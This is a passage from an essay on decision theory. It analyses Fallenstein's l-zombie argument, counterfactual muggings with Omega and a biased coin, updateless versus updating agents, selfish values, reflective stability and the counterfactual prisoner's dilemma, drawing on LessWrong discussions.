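Fallenstein also considered a case in which the observation is only very strong evidence. The puzzle comes from the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh, and *SUDT* adapts it to the biased coin. Omega puts you and 999,999 others in separate rooms and tosses the coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks everyone to choose (A) or (B). If it lands tails, Omega asks only one person, chosen at random. Humanity gets the friendly AI if the coin lands heads and everyone chooses (A), or if it lands tails and the one person asked chooses (B). Otherwise humanity dies.

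Omega was certain to ask you if the coin landed heads, and had a one-in-a-million chance of asking you if it landed tails. Now that Omega has asked, you should think heads is about a thousand times as likely as tails. Everyone in the other rooms will reason as you do, and (A) looks safe.

If everyone chooses (A) when asked, humanity survives only on heads, with a probability of 0.001. If *k* people would choose (B), where *k* is at least 1, humanity survives only if the coin lands tails and Omega happens to ask one of them. The probability of that is 0.999 × *k*/1,000,000, which reaches its maximum of 0.999 when all million would choose (B). A group of careful people who update and choose (A) will almost certainly get humanity killed, and all of them could have worked this out beforehand.

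Fallenstein explained it with l-zombies. If the coin landed tails and Omega picked somebody else, the version of you that hears the question is an l-zombie. But the person Omega asks goes through the same reasoning, so the l-zombie and the real person give the same answer. She saw the ordinary mugging as the extreme form of this case, in which the observation makes the other world impossible instead of very unlikely.

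Someone who updates can still justify (B) when tails is very unlikely, but not when it is impossible. A reader objected, about a related puzzle with copies of one person, that someone who is one of many deciders should claim only part of the responsibility for the result. In the million rooms, you have a millionth of the responsibility on heads and all of it on tails. After updating, (A) is then worth about 0.999 × 1/1,000,000 and (B) about 0.001 × 1, so (B) is roughly a thousand times better. Someone who updates can therefore get the right answer here without thinking about l-zombies. This fails in the star case because tails has a probability of zero once you have seen the star, so (B) is worth nothing whatever your share of the responsibility.

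### Whether an unrun program can be wrong

Many readers of Fallenstein's post objected to the idea of l-zombies. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant saw no problem with asking what an unrun program would output. He wrote that pi has a googolth digit (the digit at position 10^100) even if nobody calculates it, and that a decision procedure likewise has an output, though we don't know it until we run the procedure.

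A critic answered him with a program called MaybeZombie, arguing that to say an l-zombie is wrong about itself is to mix up two imaginary universes. In the first, nobody runs MaybeZombie, so it isn't conscious, but it also never thinks anything. In the second, somebody runs it and it thinks "I have experiences, so I can't be an l-zombie", but that thought is true because the program is conscious there.

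The critic also rejected the analogy with pi, because pi's digits are the same whether or not anyone calculates them, while whether MaybeZombie is conscious depends on whether somebody runs it. Another commenter compared the l-zombie to a pocket calculator that nobody ever switches on. We may be quite sure it works, but it will never display the sum of 6 and 9.

Garrabrant and this commenter turned out to nearly agree. There is a fact about what the program would output, and anyone who is actually speaking can't be an l-zombie, just as a calculator displaying 15 must be switched on.

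The second, third and fourth steps of the argument for (B) depend only on what the output would be. Questions of this kind are ordinary. As another commenter noted, statisticians have asked them for almost a century, for example about what a field would have yielded with a different fertiliser.

The fifth step is weakened more. You are certainly running, so you can't be mistaken when you conclude from the star that the coin landed heads. The argument therefore has to rest on what happens on tails if your procedure goes from that conclusion to (A), whether or not anybody is there to be mistaken. It can't rest on your being unable to tell which world you are in. Omega's rule guarantees the result on tails, but a defender of (A) already accepts this and denies only that it is a reason to choose (B) once the coin has landed heads.

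### Predicting someone without running them

Another objection targets the first step. One commenter wrote that an l-zombie has to run to do anything, and once it runs, it is no longer an l-zombie. If Omega finds out what you would say by working through your thoughts, somebody has thought those thoughts, even if the coin landed tails.

Fallenstein replied that prediction needn't work that way. She was fairly sure from reading Eliezer Yudkowsky's comments that he, the founder of LessWrong, would pay in a counterfactual mugging. Her critic pointed out that a conscious Yudkowsky had to exist to write those comments. She answered that this Yudkowsky was thinking about the mugging, and that one who actually faces Omega might still never exist.

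A supporter gave a simpler example. If you have seen a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200, you can predict without running it that it will turn 10,000 into 20,000, even if you have never seen its code.

The critic thought that this must fail when the prediction is good enough. If somebody claimed that their computer doesn't run JavaScript programs and only works out what each program would output if it ran, everyone would say that the computer runs JavaScript. Likewise, if you could answer every question exactly as MaybeZombie would, you would be running MaybeZombie. Fallenstein's side accepted that prediction at some point amounts to running MaybeZombie, but said that Omega can stop well short of that point, since it needs the answer to only one question.

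Predicting you is harder for Omega in the star case than the exchange about Yudkowsky suggests. A million years ago you had written no comments, and in the tails world you never will, because nobody with your memories of the sky lives there. Omega has to use the state of the world before the toss to predict what someone would say in a history that may never happen. If that requires following the history in detail, it may well involve simulating you. But Omega needs a margin of only about a tenth of a percentage point, and a rough model of how people like you handle such problems might provide that.

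Even if the critic is right, that doesn't support (A). Suppose that Omega can predict you only by running a conscious simulation of you before the toss. You then experience being asked once inside the simulation, however the coin lands, and again outside it only if the coin lands heads. If you count each of these occasions equally, the chance that you are in the simulation is 1/1.001, or about 99.9 per cent. If you are, the coin hasn't landed yet, and choosing (B) will probably save humanity. Someone who updates on everything they observe would therefore have good reason to choose (B). Fallenstein's version is harder because it rules out the possibility that you are in a simulation.

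### Running, not running and existing

Garrabrant himself thought the idea of an l-zombie was empty. He believed that every mathematical structure exists and that none exists more than another, so he saw no difference between computations that someone runs and those that nobody runs. He wrote that "we are all just computations", and that none of us is ever run. Another commenter called the idea incoherent because no observation could distinguish an l-zombie from a normal person. That seems to misread the definition, since an l-zombie is never run and so has no behavior to observe.

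If Garrabrant is right, the first step fails, since there is no sense in which you exist on heads but not on tails. But the inference "I exist, so the coin landed heads" also fails, and it was the main support for (A). *SUDT* makes the same point about a universe in which every possible experience really happens. In such a universe, the version of you that hears the coin landed heads also exists in the tails world, perhaps to a lesser degree, and its choice affects what happens there. Fallenstein considered the argument for (B) stronger without l-zombies than with them.

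The LessWrong user haskallcurry takes l-zombies more seriously than she did, calling them a genuine problem for theories that treat consciousness as real and as part of the physical world. haskallcurry infers that an algorithm can't be conscious, which would rule out consciousness in language models and other software. If that is true, the dispute about prediction matters much less. Provided that the software answered as you would, Omega could predict your choice by running your decision procedure in full detail on a computer, and nobody would experience anything.

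### Whether a person is a procedure

All these exchanges assume that the chooser is a computation, which can figure in a world where the person doesn't. A later critic on LessWrong was puzzled that so many people there were confident of this. The critic argued that algorithms are descriptions we use for physical processes, and that it takes a further argument to show that you should regard yourself as an algorithm and not just as the particular body making the choice. Most people would cooperate with an exact copy of themselves, but that doesn't show it, because both copies are physical beings and you can treat your own choice as evidence of what the other will do, whereas in the star case the counterpart on tails has no body.

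A defender answered that no other approach seemed to make decision theory well defined. An AI that knows its own source code S can take "the consequences of my choosing (B)" to mean whatever follows logically from the statement that S outputs (B). No physical system, however intelligent, could know itself in enough physical detail to do the equivalent. But the defender didn't know how to apply this approach to human beings, who don't know their own source code, and was somewhat suspicious of it for that reason.

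This disagreement affects which option you choose. If you think of yourself as a physical person, you ask what to expect if your brain decides on (B), given everything you know. You know that the coin landed heads, so you should expect the end of humanity, and you choose (A). Fallenstein's argument leads you to (B) only if you identify with the decision procedure and ask what follows wherever anything depends on its output.

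Some who do think this way distinguish a person from their decision procedure, which is much smaller. A predictor might have no idea what you would draw on a blank sheet of paper and still know how you would answer a simple question with two options. This makes Omega's task more believable. It also means that only a small part of you may figure in both worlds, perhaps a part you share with many other people. The argument for (B) can still hold in that case, but it is less natural to say that *you* make a difference on tails.

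### Believing heads and choosing (B)

Fallenstein thought that a person who chooses (B) should act as if they hadn't updated, but should still update to know what the world is like, and not pretend that the coin might have landed tails. She considered the updated picture fundamentally unnecessary for decisions. She expected a properly designed AI to be approximately updateless and to use updated probabilities only for intermediate calculations, with no basic role for "I compute, therefore I am". But as a human she wanted a picture of the physical world for its own sake, and the earlier defence of updating allowed her to have one, because a conscious person who sees an ordinary star and believes in heads is always right.

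The defence covers only a small universe, in which nobody actually has the mistaken thoughts. A week later, Fallenstein, posting on LessWrong as Benya, discussed a universe in which every mathematically possible experience really occurs (*I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, Benya 2014). She explained to a reader that the fact that your world looks simple would not then show that it is simple, because many complicated worlds look just as simple from inside. The people in those worlds are as conscious as you are, and they are wrong about what their world is like. If the universe is like that, her reason for trusting the updated picture no longer works, but her argument for (B) still does.

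She also asked how one should feel, and advised choosing (B) and being deeply sad about it. By the prior, a person who chooses (B) has very probably saved humanity, but being cheerful about that does no good in either world. A cheerful person exists only if the coin landed heads, and then humanity is about to die, so the feeling doesn't fit the facts. If the coin landed tails, humanity survives, but the cheerfulness is part of a computation that nobody runs.

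One commenter disagreed, saying that anyone who has made a good moral choice and saved humanity should be happy, because their feelings would then agree with their preferences. That fits someone who learns that the plan has worked, but in the star case the person announcing (B) has just learned that it hasn't.

Fallenstein applied the same distinction between choosing and feeling to her old dispute with Dai over the Great Filter. In a 2010 post, she had opposed pressing Dai's doomsday button. In 2014 she agreed that one should press it, but she still rejected Dai's inference about news. On her revised view, you can be right to place a catastrophe in the future when you have the choice, and still have no reason to be glad when you learn that one lies ahead.

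## A third view: the answer depends on what the agent cares about

You can accept everything Fallenstein claims about decision procedures and still choose (A), if you don't care what happens in the tails world. A reader of *SUDT* made this point in the comments. Fallenstein's model gives a friendly AI a value of 1 and the end of humanity a value of 0, no matter which world they occur in. The reader thought the model favored (B) because of these values, not because of the theory.

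The reader proposed four outcomes instead of two:

- +Me, a good outcome in the world the agent lives in
- −Me, a bad outcome in that world
- +NotMe, a good outcome in some other world
- −NotMe, a bad outcome in some other world

The agent likes +Me best and −Me least. It gives the other two the same value, somewhere in between, because it decides as if other worlds did not exist. Suppose +Me is worth 1, −Me is worth 0, and the other two are worth 0.5 each. Judged from the prior:

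- (A) is worth 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005
- (B) is worth 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.4995

(A) scores 0.001 higher, and the margin would be the same whatever number we gave to the NotMe outcomes. The agent has not updated, since it still gives tails a probability of 0.999. It chooses (A) because it values all the possible outcomes on tails equally.

The reader replied to the objection that such an agent condemns many other versions of itself by saying that people can care much more about their own fate than about the fate of those other versions. The objection is even weaker in the star case, because the tails world contains no version of you, only other people living under a purple star. This also makes the label "Me" slightly misleading. Someone ready to die for strangers might still think that only people who exist can be helped or harmed, and therefore that (B) kills billions of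 people without helping anyone.

Another LessWrong user doubted that such indifference needs a defence at all. The user argued that we can easily imagine someone who enjoys hammer blows to the skull, so it should be no harder to imagine someone who doesn't care what would have happened if a coin had landed differently. Wei Dai replied to a similar remark that anyone who expects to meet counterfactual muggings would want their future self to care about the other world, since this makes their present self better off. His argument works for Nesov's hundred dollars, but nobody who grew up under an ordinary star was ever in a position to gain from caring about the purple one.

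### How little concern (B) needs

Total indifference is extreme, and Dai wondered about people who only care *less* about worlds in which they don't exist. Let *w* be the weight you give to a gain or loss in the world that didn't happen, compared with the same gain or loss in the actual one. Fallenstein assumes a weight of 1, and the reader assumes a weight of 0. In the star case, (B) is then worth 0.999*w* and (A) is worth 0.001, so (B) is better if *w* is above 1/999, the threshold of about a thousandth given earlier.

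The same sum works for any case of this kind. Paying is better when *w* is greater than

(chance of the losing side × what paying costs there) / (chance of the winning side × what it brings there)

Dai's own example was a mugging in which the prize is $101 and the payment $100. A fully updateless agent would still pay, for an expected gain of 50 cents. Someone with a weight of 0.95 would refuse, because paying is worth about −$2 to them.

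| Case | Chance of losing side and winning side | Cost and gain | Paying, or (B), wins when *w* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star case | 0.001 and 0.999 | equal | 0.001 |
| Nesov's mugging | 0.5 and 0.5 | $100 and $10,000 | 0.01 |
| Dai's small-margin mugging | 0.5 and 0.5 | $100 and $101 | 0.99 |
| Fallenstein's digit of pi (2010) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 999 and 1,000 | 0.999 |

A person with a fairly ordinary preference for the actual world could therefore refuse Dai's offer and choose (B) in the star case without being inconsistent. Suppose you care about the purple-star people one per cent as much as about the people around you. (B) is then worth 0.00999 to you and (A) 0.001, so (B) is worth about ten times as much. You will act like someone who cares about both worlds equally and thinks tails is about 91 per cent likely.

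The size of the stakes makes no difference, because replacing a hundred dollars with the human race raises the loss and the gain together, and only their ratio matters. The result depends on the coin's bias. If Omega had used a fair coin, the threshold would be 1, and the slightest preference for the actual world would favour (A).

If Omega is a poor predictor, the tails world needs more weight for (B) to be the better choice. If choosing (B) raises the probability that Omega predicted (B) by *d*, then *w* × *d* has to exceed 1/999. When *d* is only ten percentage points, the tails world still needs a weight of only about one per cent, so moderate doubt about Omega combined with a moderate preference for real people isn't enough to defend (A).

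Dai also suggested that a person's values might have two parts, one concerned with others that observation never changes, and one concerned with oneself that changes as one learns more. In the star case, suppose the friendly AI is worth 1 to humanity in either world, plus an extra *s* to you if you are there to enjoy it. You are there only on heads, so (A) is worth 0.001 × (1 + *s*) and (B) is worth 0.999. You should choose (A) only if *s* is more than 998, meaning that you value your own share of the good outcome more than 998 times as much as everybody else's combined.

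The reader who proposed the four outcomes later allowed some concern for other worlds, though much less than for the agent's own. The reader still leaned towards (A), but hesitated somewhat if the coin was heavily weighted towards tails, suspecting that such an unlikely result hadn't really happened and that Omega might be running a simulation. Fallenstein's version rules this out, so the choice depends only on how much the agent cares about each world. At Fallenstein's odds, (A) is the better choice only if the agent cares about other worlds less than a 999th as much as its own.

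### Fallenstein's replies

Posting as Benya, Fallenstein first answered that what you value is part of the definition of the problem. A decision theory takes your values as given and specifies how to act on them. If you would prefer humanity to be wiped out, you should choose (A) under SUDT, because (A) is the option most likely to end humanity according to the prior. Someone who doesn't care about a friendly AI unless they get to take part should also choose (A).

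But she denied that this leaves the mugging unsolved. A person with no selfish preferences who values both worlds equally will choose (A) for the good of the world if they update first, and (B) if they don't. Their values alone don't determine which they choose, so there is a real question for decision theory, and SUDT gives a definite answer.

The reader had suggested that the theory exclude selfish and parochial values, or require people to choose behind a "veil of ignorance", as if they didn't know who they were. If the veil also hid which world they were in, everybody would choose (B). But this would be a moral principle, and someone would have to defend it as one.

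Fallenstein thought the reader's comment also raised a harder problem. Perhaps people who feel they should update are expressing a value without realising it. If you treat every outcome in a world where you don't consciously exist as equally good, you get the same answer in the mugging as if you had updated. *SUDT* uses ordinary, unadjusted values, and she admitted that she needed to justify this in her argument from l-zombies and hadn't yet done so.

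It can be hard to tell whether someone refuses Omega because of what they believe or because of what they value. In an essay against dynamic consistency, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that you should decide by your present evidence, even if your earlier self would object. He assumes that the two selves mostly share their values and differ in what they know. A reader, summarising what this means for the mugging, said that the later self doesn't care about the other branch after seeing tails, which implies that the two selves differ in their values. The person's behaviour in front of Omega wouldn't show which description is right.

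Fallenstein gave two reasons for using unadjusted values. One is that adjusted values give odd results when your choice affects whether you exist. The other comes from a thought experiment in which she asked what she would value if she were an l-zombie that could influence the real world. She found that she would "definitely" not "completely stop caring".

In the star case, it is enough to keep caring a little, even with a weight of only a thousandth. However, the thought experiment may not test the right thing. If Fallenstein is an l-zombie, the coin landed tails and the purple-star people are real. A defender of (A) can agree that one should care about them in that case, and deny only that one should care about them when they don't exist.

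Both sides could say that they care only about the actual world. If this means whichever world turns out to be real, (B) is the best policy, because the prior probability that the real world has a purple star is 999 in 1,000. If it means *this* world, the one with the ordinary star, the best policy is (A). The second reading is awkward because you use the same decision procedure, with the same values, on tails as on heads. If those values are fixed on the world with the ordinary star, then on tails you sacrifice real people for a world that never came about, which is what critics of (B) object to on heads.

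The complaint also depends on the tails world not being real. The reader remarked that if every possible world exists, or every branch in many-worlds quantum mechanics, then caring only about our own starts to look parochial. The people under the purple star would be distant but real people, and giving them a weight below a thousandth would be very hard to defend.

### Selfish agents

In the same discussion, Dai was less confident than Fallenstein. He was no longer totally sure that updateless decision theory handles the mugging correctly, because the theory doesn't fit selfish values. Two copies of an updateless agent agree about how much each of them matters, whereas each copy of a typical selfish human cares more about itself. Dai thought this kind of selfishness was closely related to the feeling that one should choose (A). Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating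 beliefs*, showed that in puzzles about agents who are unsure which person they are or what time it is, the right decisions also depend on whether the agents are selfish or altruistic towards one another.

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai had described three ways one might design a selfish agent.

One kind of agent values only what it perceives. Dai's example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns from its inputs. AIXI is so idealised that it is unclear how it would understand the mugging, so a commenter suggested a simpler agent. This agent considers only two environments, one for each way the coin might land, and gives each a probability of one half. Once Omega reports the result, the agent gives the actual environment a probability of 1 and refuses to pay.

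Another agent has fixed values that include a detailed description of itself, written when the agent was made. It wants whoever fits that description to do well in every possible world. In Nesov's case, that includes the person who would have received $10,000, so the agent pays.

An agent with the remaining design begins by caring about everyone. Each time it makes an observation, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. By the time Omega asks for the money, the agent no longer cares about the person who saw the coin land the other way, so it refuses.

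All three agents choose (A) in the star case. This is expected of the two that refuse Nesov's Omega, but the agent with the built-in description also chooses (A) because nobody in the purple-star world fits that description, so it has nothing to gain there. Selfishness therefore leads to (A) even in an agent that never updates its values and would pay in the ordinary mugging.

Humans can't have been made with built-in descriptions, since no one is born with a detailed account of themselves in their brain. One commenter thought humans don't need such an account, because a goal can point to whoever has it, just as the same position in a file picks out different data on different computers. Dai thought it plausible that people are selfish in one of the other two ways, or once were and have since fixed their values in place.

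Those two designs are unstable, as an example in the comments shows. Someone is about to copy you, and one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, you hope it will give the other copy two units, because you might turn out to be either one. But once the copying is done, a selfish copy will take the one unit for itself. So you would want to change your values before the copying.

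An AI whose concern for others shrinks with each observation would freeze its values as they are now. Dai pointed out that a human might instead decide that this shrinking was a mistake and rewind their values to an earlier state. In the star case, freezing leads to (A). Rewinding to a time before you had any evidence of the star's colour leads to (B), because you would again care about people under either star. But Dai noted that rewinding to before your first observation removes your selfishness altogether. He considered a third possibility, that people might keep an "irrational" way of deciding because they value having one that isn't too alien, but reached no conclusion.

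In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai still regarded the problem as open. Values that refer to "me", "here" or "now" are unstable in an agent that can change itself. Updateless decision theory avoids this instability by assuming agents have no such values, but humans seem to have them.

This worry about selfishness applies to only some of the people who choose (A). A commenter asked Dai whether humans are truly selfish or just act on a false, unspoken assumption that other people's experiences aren't as real as their own. That assumption is false when the other person is a living copy of you. But if the coin landed heads, nobody ever lived under a purple star, so an altruist who disregards the people who would have lived there isn't mistaken about how real anyone's experiences are.

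### Bargaining with someone who isn't there

A commenter on Fallenstein's l-zombies post suggested treating the mugging as a conflict of interest. If you don't care what happens when you don't exist, the versions of you in the two outcomes of the coin flip want different things, and they can bargain, as people with different values usually do. If you do care, it is unclear why your existence should matter to the decision.

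A 2023 reply to Dai made a similar proposal about copies. The writer compared a selfish copy to a person who values the near future so highly that they keep abandoning their own plans. Both may describe human psychology accurately, the writer argued, but a rational agent should be able to negotiate with its other selves and arrive at one consistent set of values. Dai was still not convinced that this proposal, or the larger theory behind it, was close to a full solution.

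Nesov's case involves at least two people, one who is asked for $100 and one who might get $10,000, while the star case involves only one. The nearest thing to a second person there is the l-zombie on tails, and if it shares your indifference to worlds where it doesn't exist, it has no reason to ask for (B).

Even if the party on tails did want (B), it couldn't bargain with you for it. Omega asks for a decision only on heads, so that party would have nothing to offer in return. The obvious compromise between (A) and (B), choosing at random, would fail too, because Omega destroys humanity on tails if it can't make a confident prediction.

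### When both sides have to pay

Two LessWrong users independently devised a mugging with this feature, called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the counterfactual version, the players are you and the person you would have been if the coin had landed the other way.

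Omega tosses a fair coin and tells you the result. Whatever the result, Omega asks you for $100, then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | You receive on heads | You receive on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

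An agent that doesn't care about the other side refuses on either result because refusing saves $100, so it always ends up with nothing. An agent that pays on either result always gets $9,900, so the refuser does worse even in the one world it cares about. One of the inventors could think of no situation in which the uncaring agent was certain to do better, and took this as a sign that the caring agent is more rational.

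In our own version of the star case, Omega tossed the biased coin a million years ago and turned Alpha Centauri purple if it landed tails, but harmed nobody. Today Omega approaches you if the coin landed heads. If it landed tails, Omega instead approaches someone who grew up under a purple star but makes decisions as you do. In either case, Omega asks for permission to ruin the world's harvests for a year. It will create a friendly AI if it predicted that the person it would have approached had the coin landed the other way would agree. Let the friendly AI have a value of 100 and the lost harvests a value of -1.

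| Who agrees | Ordinary-star world | Purple-star world |
|---|---|---|
| Both people | 99 | 99 |
| Only the ordinary-star person | −1 | 100 |
| Only the purple-star person | 100 | −1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If both agree, humanity gets its friendly AI under either star, so neither the odds of the toss nor *w* matters any longer. You have known all your life that the star is ordinary, and you never had a reason to commit in advance to agreeing. Even so, this world does better if you and your counterpart are people who agree rather than people who refuse.

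One critic of the dilemma argued that this does not count against indifference to the tails world, because the person who pays gains in the *actual* world. You know that Omega has predicted what your counterpart would do and that the two of you tend to decide alike, so your paying goes together with a prediction that earns you $10,000. The same reasoning leads people to leave the second box in Newcomb's problem, and it requires no concern for a counterfactual self. In the mugging, however, paying does no good in the actual world, so the only reason to pay is to help someone else.

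The inventor who was defending the dilemma answered that the two decisions needn't match, since one person sees heads and the other sees tails. The critic compared this to putting identical twins in rooms with different-coloured walls and asking each whether to cooperate. One would still expect the twins to do the same thing. If a star's colour affects your reasoning no more than a wall's colour does, one would expect the decisions to match in the star version too.

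The inventor then proposed charging $200 on tails and $100 on heads. The two requests would no longer be equivalent, so deciding consistently wouldn't guarantee the same answer to both. You would have to compare whole policies. But someone who would pay either charge still comes out ahead in the actual world, by $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails.

The inventor conceded that paying in the two-sided case doesn't commit anyone to paying in the ordinary mugging. He maintained that the two-sided case still refutes the idea that one should consider only possibilities consistent with what one knows, and that it gives us reason to judge policies instead of single acts. But an agent can judge policies and still give the tails world no weight. The agent with four outcomes does this, and it finds that choosing (A) is the best policy in the original star case. It can also agree to lose the harvests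 if it believes that its counterpart will decide as it does, because it expects a friendly AI in its own world in return, whereas (B) offers that world nothing.

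## Whether a stable agent must choose (B)

If you expected to meet Nesov's Omega tomorrow and could rewrite your decision procedure tonight, you would turn yourself into someone who pays. So if a theory implies that you should refuse, it also implies that you should replace it when you can. This argument for paying doesn't depend on what you care about, or on whether you think of yourself as a computation. An agent is *reflectively stable* if it wouldn't change its decision procedure even if it could.

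Agents that update want to become updateless, and updateless agents want to stay as they are. It doesn't follow that any agent that has finished improving itself must choose (B), though Fallenstein always found this argument compelling and it seems to carry over to the star case. The error is easiest to see if we attach dates to the rewriting and the toss.

### Rewriting in year 0

Suppose an agent updates on everything it sees and wants only for humanity to get the friendly AI. In year 0 it becomes able to rewrite its decision procedure. By then it has already seen Alpha Centauri and knows the star is ordinary.

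Suppose that Omega will make its prediction and toss its biased coin in year 10, with no star involved. In year 0, the probability of tails is 0.999. If the agent rewrites itself then to choose (B) on heads, humanity has a 0.999 chance of getting the friendly AI, and if it rewrites itself to choose (A), the chance is 0.001. So it rewrites itself to choose (B). If the coin then lands heads, the agent chooses (B) even though it knows exactly what (B) will do.

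Suppose that Omega tossed the coin a million years before year 0, and that tails would have turned the star purple. In year 0 the agent asks what it would want to do if Omega appeared and explained this. The agent has seen an ordinary star, so if that explanation is true, the coin landed heads. (A) is then worth 1 and (B) is worth 0, so the agent writes in (A).

A single agent can follow both instructions. It judges every game by the probabilities it had in year 0, so it will see no reason to rewrite itself again in year 5 or year 50. It is reflectively stable and pays in muggings that begin after year 0, but it chooses (A) in the star case.

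If the coin is old but its result stays hidden until year 10, the outcome depends on how the original agent evaluates the consequences of rewriting itself. An evidential agent treats its decision to write in (B) as good evidence that Omega predicted (B) long ago, so it writes in (B). A causal agent reasons that nothing it does in year 0 can alter an old prediction and that (B) can therefore only do harm, so it writes in (A).

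A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) would turn itself into a different agent, which LessWrong writers call "son of CDT". Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online reference work, describes how this agent behaves in Newcomb's problem. The agent takes only one box if Omega examines it after the rewriting, but takes both if Omega examined the original agent and worked out from that what its successor would do. Any further agents it creates will still care about the moment when the original agent first wrote code.

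This can seem short-sighted, since Omega could have foreseen the rewriting. One participant in a LessWrong discussion explained it with the example of an agent that rewrites itself at 7 p.m. The agent calculates that it can no longer affect an Omega that read its code before then, so it keeps taking both boxes in that case and expects an extra thousand dollars. If it had reasoned "but Omega knows I will change my code", it would have taken one box to begin with.

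| When Omega predicts and tosses | What the agent knows in year 0 | Causal agent after rewriting | Evidential agent after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | The toss lies ahead | (B) | (B) |
| A million years ago, with the result hidden until year 10 | Nothing about the result | (A) | (B) |
| A million years ago, with the star showing the result | The star is ordinary | (A) | (A) |

An agent that is updateless from a prior of 0.999 for tails chooses (B) in every row. But both rewritten agents are also stable, and they choose (A) in the star case.

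### Updateless from where?

Garrabrant, who doubted that l-zombies mean anything, found "son of" agents in general unsatisfying to think about. To predict what son of X will do, you have to work out what X would write, then reason about a new agent that you probably understand less well than X. He also thought that anyone with a good reason to like such an agent would have given it a better name. A reader answered that if we trust X's decisions, we should also trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't, we are in trouble anyway.

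Garrabrant's main point was that an updateless agent is the same thing as the "son" of an earlier agent. Suppose that an agent gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself. Its later version follows a policy that the earlier version chose before it could know what the later version knows. That is what people mean by both terms.

If he is right, an agent is always updateless from some starting point, and it keeps the beliefs and the way of counting consequences that it had then. The agent that rewrites itself in year 0 refuses to update on anything it learns afterwards, but it treats the ordinary star as settled. To get from stability to (B), one has to explain why the agent's prior should date from before anyone knew the star's colour, since an agent with a later prior can also be stable.

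### Why nobody can exploit the person who chooses (A)

An unstable agent can lose money through its own choices. In Fallenstein's example, an agent pays $1 to enter Nesov's game and then keeps the $100 on tails, so it has spent the dollar for nothing. An agent that foresaw its own refusal would keep the dollar but miss a game worth $4,949 to anyone who can stick to a plan.

The complaint against such an agent relies on a principle discussed in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. The principle is that you should not make a series of choices if you know in advance that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Paying the dollar and then keeping the hundred violates this principle.

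To be exploited in this way, a person must value a plan at one moment and drop it later. If the coin landed and the sign of the result appeared before the person existed, there is no earlier moment at which they value the plan. Once the star was explained to them, they would refuse at any age to pay to enter Omega's game, so they lose no entry fee by choosing (A).

This assumes that they understand what the star means whenever they receive an offer. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* argues that a commitment is useful only if the person fully understands the situation and has a chance to commit, both before learning the crucial fact. In the star case, people learn the crucial fact, the star's colour, in childhood and learn what it shows much later, if at all.

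### Knowing the colour without knowing what it marks

The following calculation is our own. Suppose Omega explains its game over two days. On Monday it describes the coin, the choice and the prediction, and adds that Alpha Centauri's colour shows how the coin landed. On Tuesday it says which colour marks which result.

On Monday you don't know whether purple marks tails or heads, so you give each an even chance. You know that the star is ordinary, but you learn nothing about the toss from this, so tails keeps its probability of 0.999. You should therefore think it very likely that an ordinary star marks tails. If it does, the heads world would have had a purple star, and Omega has acted on its prediction of what you would have chosen there.

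You could commit yourself on Monday in four ways. The last column gives the value of each to someone who has heard Monday's explanation but never learned the star's colour.

| Commitment | If ordinary marks heads (0.001) | If ordinary marks tails (0.999) | Value on Monday | Value without knowing the colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) under any star | Friendly AI | Ruin | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| (B) under any star | Ruin | Friendly AI | 0.999 | 0.999 |
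| (B) only under a purple star | Friendly AI | Friendly AI | 1 | 0.5 |
| (B) only under an ordinary star | Ruin | Ruin | 0 | 0.5 |

So the 2010 argument's premise that nobody ever had a motive to commit to (B) is too strong as stated. On Monday you would much rather be bound to choose (B) whatever the star's colour than be bound to choose (A) whatever its colour. You would prefer this even if, before taking the star's actual colour into account, you had been 99 per cent sure that purple marks tails.

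But you can do better by committing to (B) only under a purple star. This gains just as much if the coin landed tails and loses nothing if it landed heads, whatever odds you give to the two meanings of the colours. On Tuesday Omega reveals that purple marks tails, so you know that the coin landed heads, and under your commitment you choose (A). The premise therefore still holds in a narrower form, that nobody who knew the star's colour and could make a commitment depend on it had a motive to commit to (B) under an ordinary star.

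People may not be able to make such precise commitments. If all you can do on Monday is become, by habit or resolve, the kind of person who goes along with Omega, that is worth doing. It will then lead you to (B) on Tuesday. The same is true if Omega can detect only general dispositions like this. The argument for (A) works better for an AI that can write exact rules into its own code than for a person trying to build a character.

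A commenter on Fallenstein's 2014 post, crediting Lauro Langosco, raised a related objection to her version in which the sky is blue but Omega would have turned it green if the coin had landed the other way. Someone can make commitments about logical facts as well as observations. They know that the sky is blue, but they don't update when Omega explains what this implies for their choice and its results. The commenter argued that knowing the colour makes no difference to such a person as long as they don't know what it implies.

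The table suggests that seeing the star's colour does make a difference. Someone who has never learned the colour does best by committing to (B) under any star, which is worth 0.999, compared with 0.5 for committing to (B) only under purple. Once they have seen an ordinary star, committing to (B) only under purple is better, even though they still don't know what the colour means. The commenter is right only about commitments that ignore the colour.

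The comment ends by recommending refusal, arguing that refusing changes only the situation in which Omega approaches you, not humanity's chances. That reasoning fits another puzzle in the same post, where Omega's prediction doesn't affect whether humanity survives. In the star case, however, the prediction determines whether humanity survives if the coin landed tails.

### The philosophers' debate about binding

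Philosophers have similarly disputed whether it counts against a decision rule that its followers would do better if they could bind themselves in advance. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) defends such rules with a puzzle called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within the hour. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden.

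Eve considers each piece separately. If she is going to take only finitely many others, one more does no harm. If she is going to take infinitely many others, she will have to leave the Garden anyway and might as well take this one too. If she is sure that her choice about one piece won't influence the rest, this reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and has to leave.

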